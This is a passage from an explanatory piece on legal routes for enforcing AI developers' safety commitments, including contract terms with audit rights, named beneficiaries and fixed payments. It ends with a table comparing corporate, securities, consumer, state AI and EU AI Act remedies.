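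### Contracts that outsiders could enforce

A safety framework is usually not a contract, because the company publishes it without receiving anything specific in return. A reader who relied on it therefore has little basis to sue. Voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord have the same weakness. An employee who gave up another job because of a clear written assurance might have a claim, but only for personal losses.

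Even a signed contract normally gives rights only to the parties. Outsiders can sue if the parties meant to give them that right, but courts are reluctant to assume they did. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let Santa Clara County, which ran public clinics, sue drug makers for overcharging the clinics in breach of agreements with the federal government. The agreements limited what the clinics paid but gave them no right to enforce the limit.

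Companies could write a right to enforce safety commitments into their contracts. Suppose a hospital group buys access to a developer's AI model. The contract could make the developer's safety framework binding and fix the version that applies, so that the developer could not change its obligations by editing its website. It could also let an independent auditor inspect the test records, and name a patients' charity as a beneficiary with the power to ask a court to enforce the terms.

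The audit right may be the most valuable of these, since nobody can sue over a skipped test they don't know about. If the hospital group preferred a quick settlement or feared losing the model, the charity could ask a judge to order the promised trials, but only if the contract clearly allowed this.

A fixed payment would spare the hospital group from proving its losses. If 200 large customers each had a $5 million clause, skipping the trials would cost the developer $1 billion, half of what it gained by launching early. Courts enforce such clauses only when the sum is a reasonable estimate of the customer's loss, so the parties could not inflate it just to deter a breach.

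Developers would resist these terms, and most customers are too small to insist on them, but large banks, cloud providers and governments could. A government that made following a safety framework a condition of payment could also use the False Claims Act against a supplier that lied about doing so. The Pentagon has spent 2026 trying to remove suppliers' restrictions, so a civilian agency or a large private buyer is more likely to demand such terms first.

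| Tool | Who can act | What they must prove | What they can win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public benefit corporation law | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million of stock if the company is listed and that is less | The directors were uninformed or conflicted, or no sensible person would have approved | A court order; seldom damages |
| Directors' duty to supervise | Shareholders | The board acted in bad faith by not monitoring a vital risk or by ignoring warnings | Damages, paid to the company |
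| Prospectus liability | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | An important statement was false or misleading | Losses below the offer price |
| Fraud on the market | Investors; the SEC | The company knew that a specific statement was false, or was reckless; investors must also prove a loss | Damages; fines if the SEC sues |
| Shareholder proposal | Holders of voting stock who meet the SEC's minimum | Nothing, but they need votes | Usually a recommendation that the board can ignore |
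| California consumer law | The attorney general; private plaintiffs who lost money or property | A practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive | A court order and the return of money; for the state, also $2,500 per violation |
| Public nuisance law | The attorney general and some other public bodies | Substantial, unreasonable harm to a public right | An order to stop the harm or pay to repair it |
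| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State attorneys general | The company broke a duty in the law; in California this includes breaking its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The developer broke its duties under the Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover; withdrawal of the model |
| Private contract | The parties and any beneficiary they name | The company broke a term | Damages, a fixed payment or sometimes a court order |
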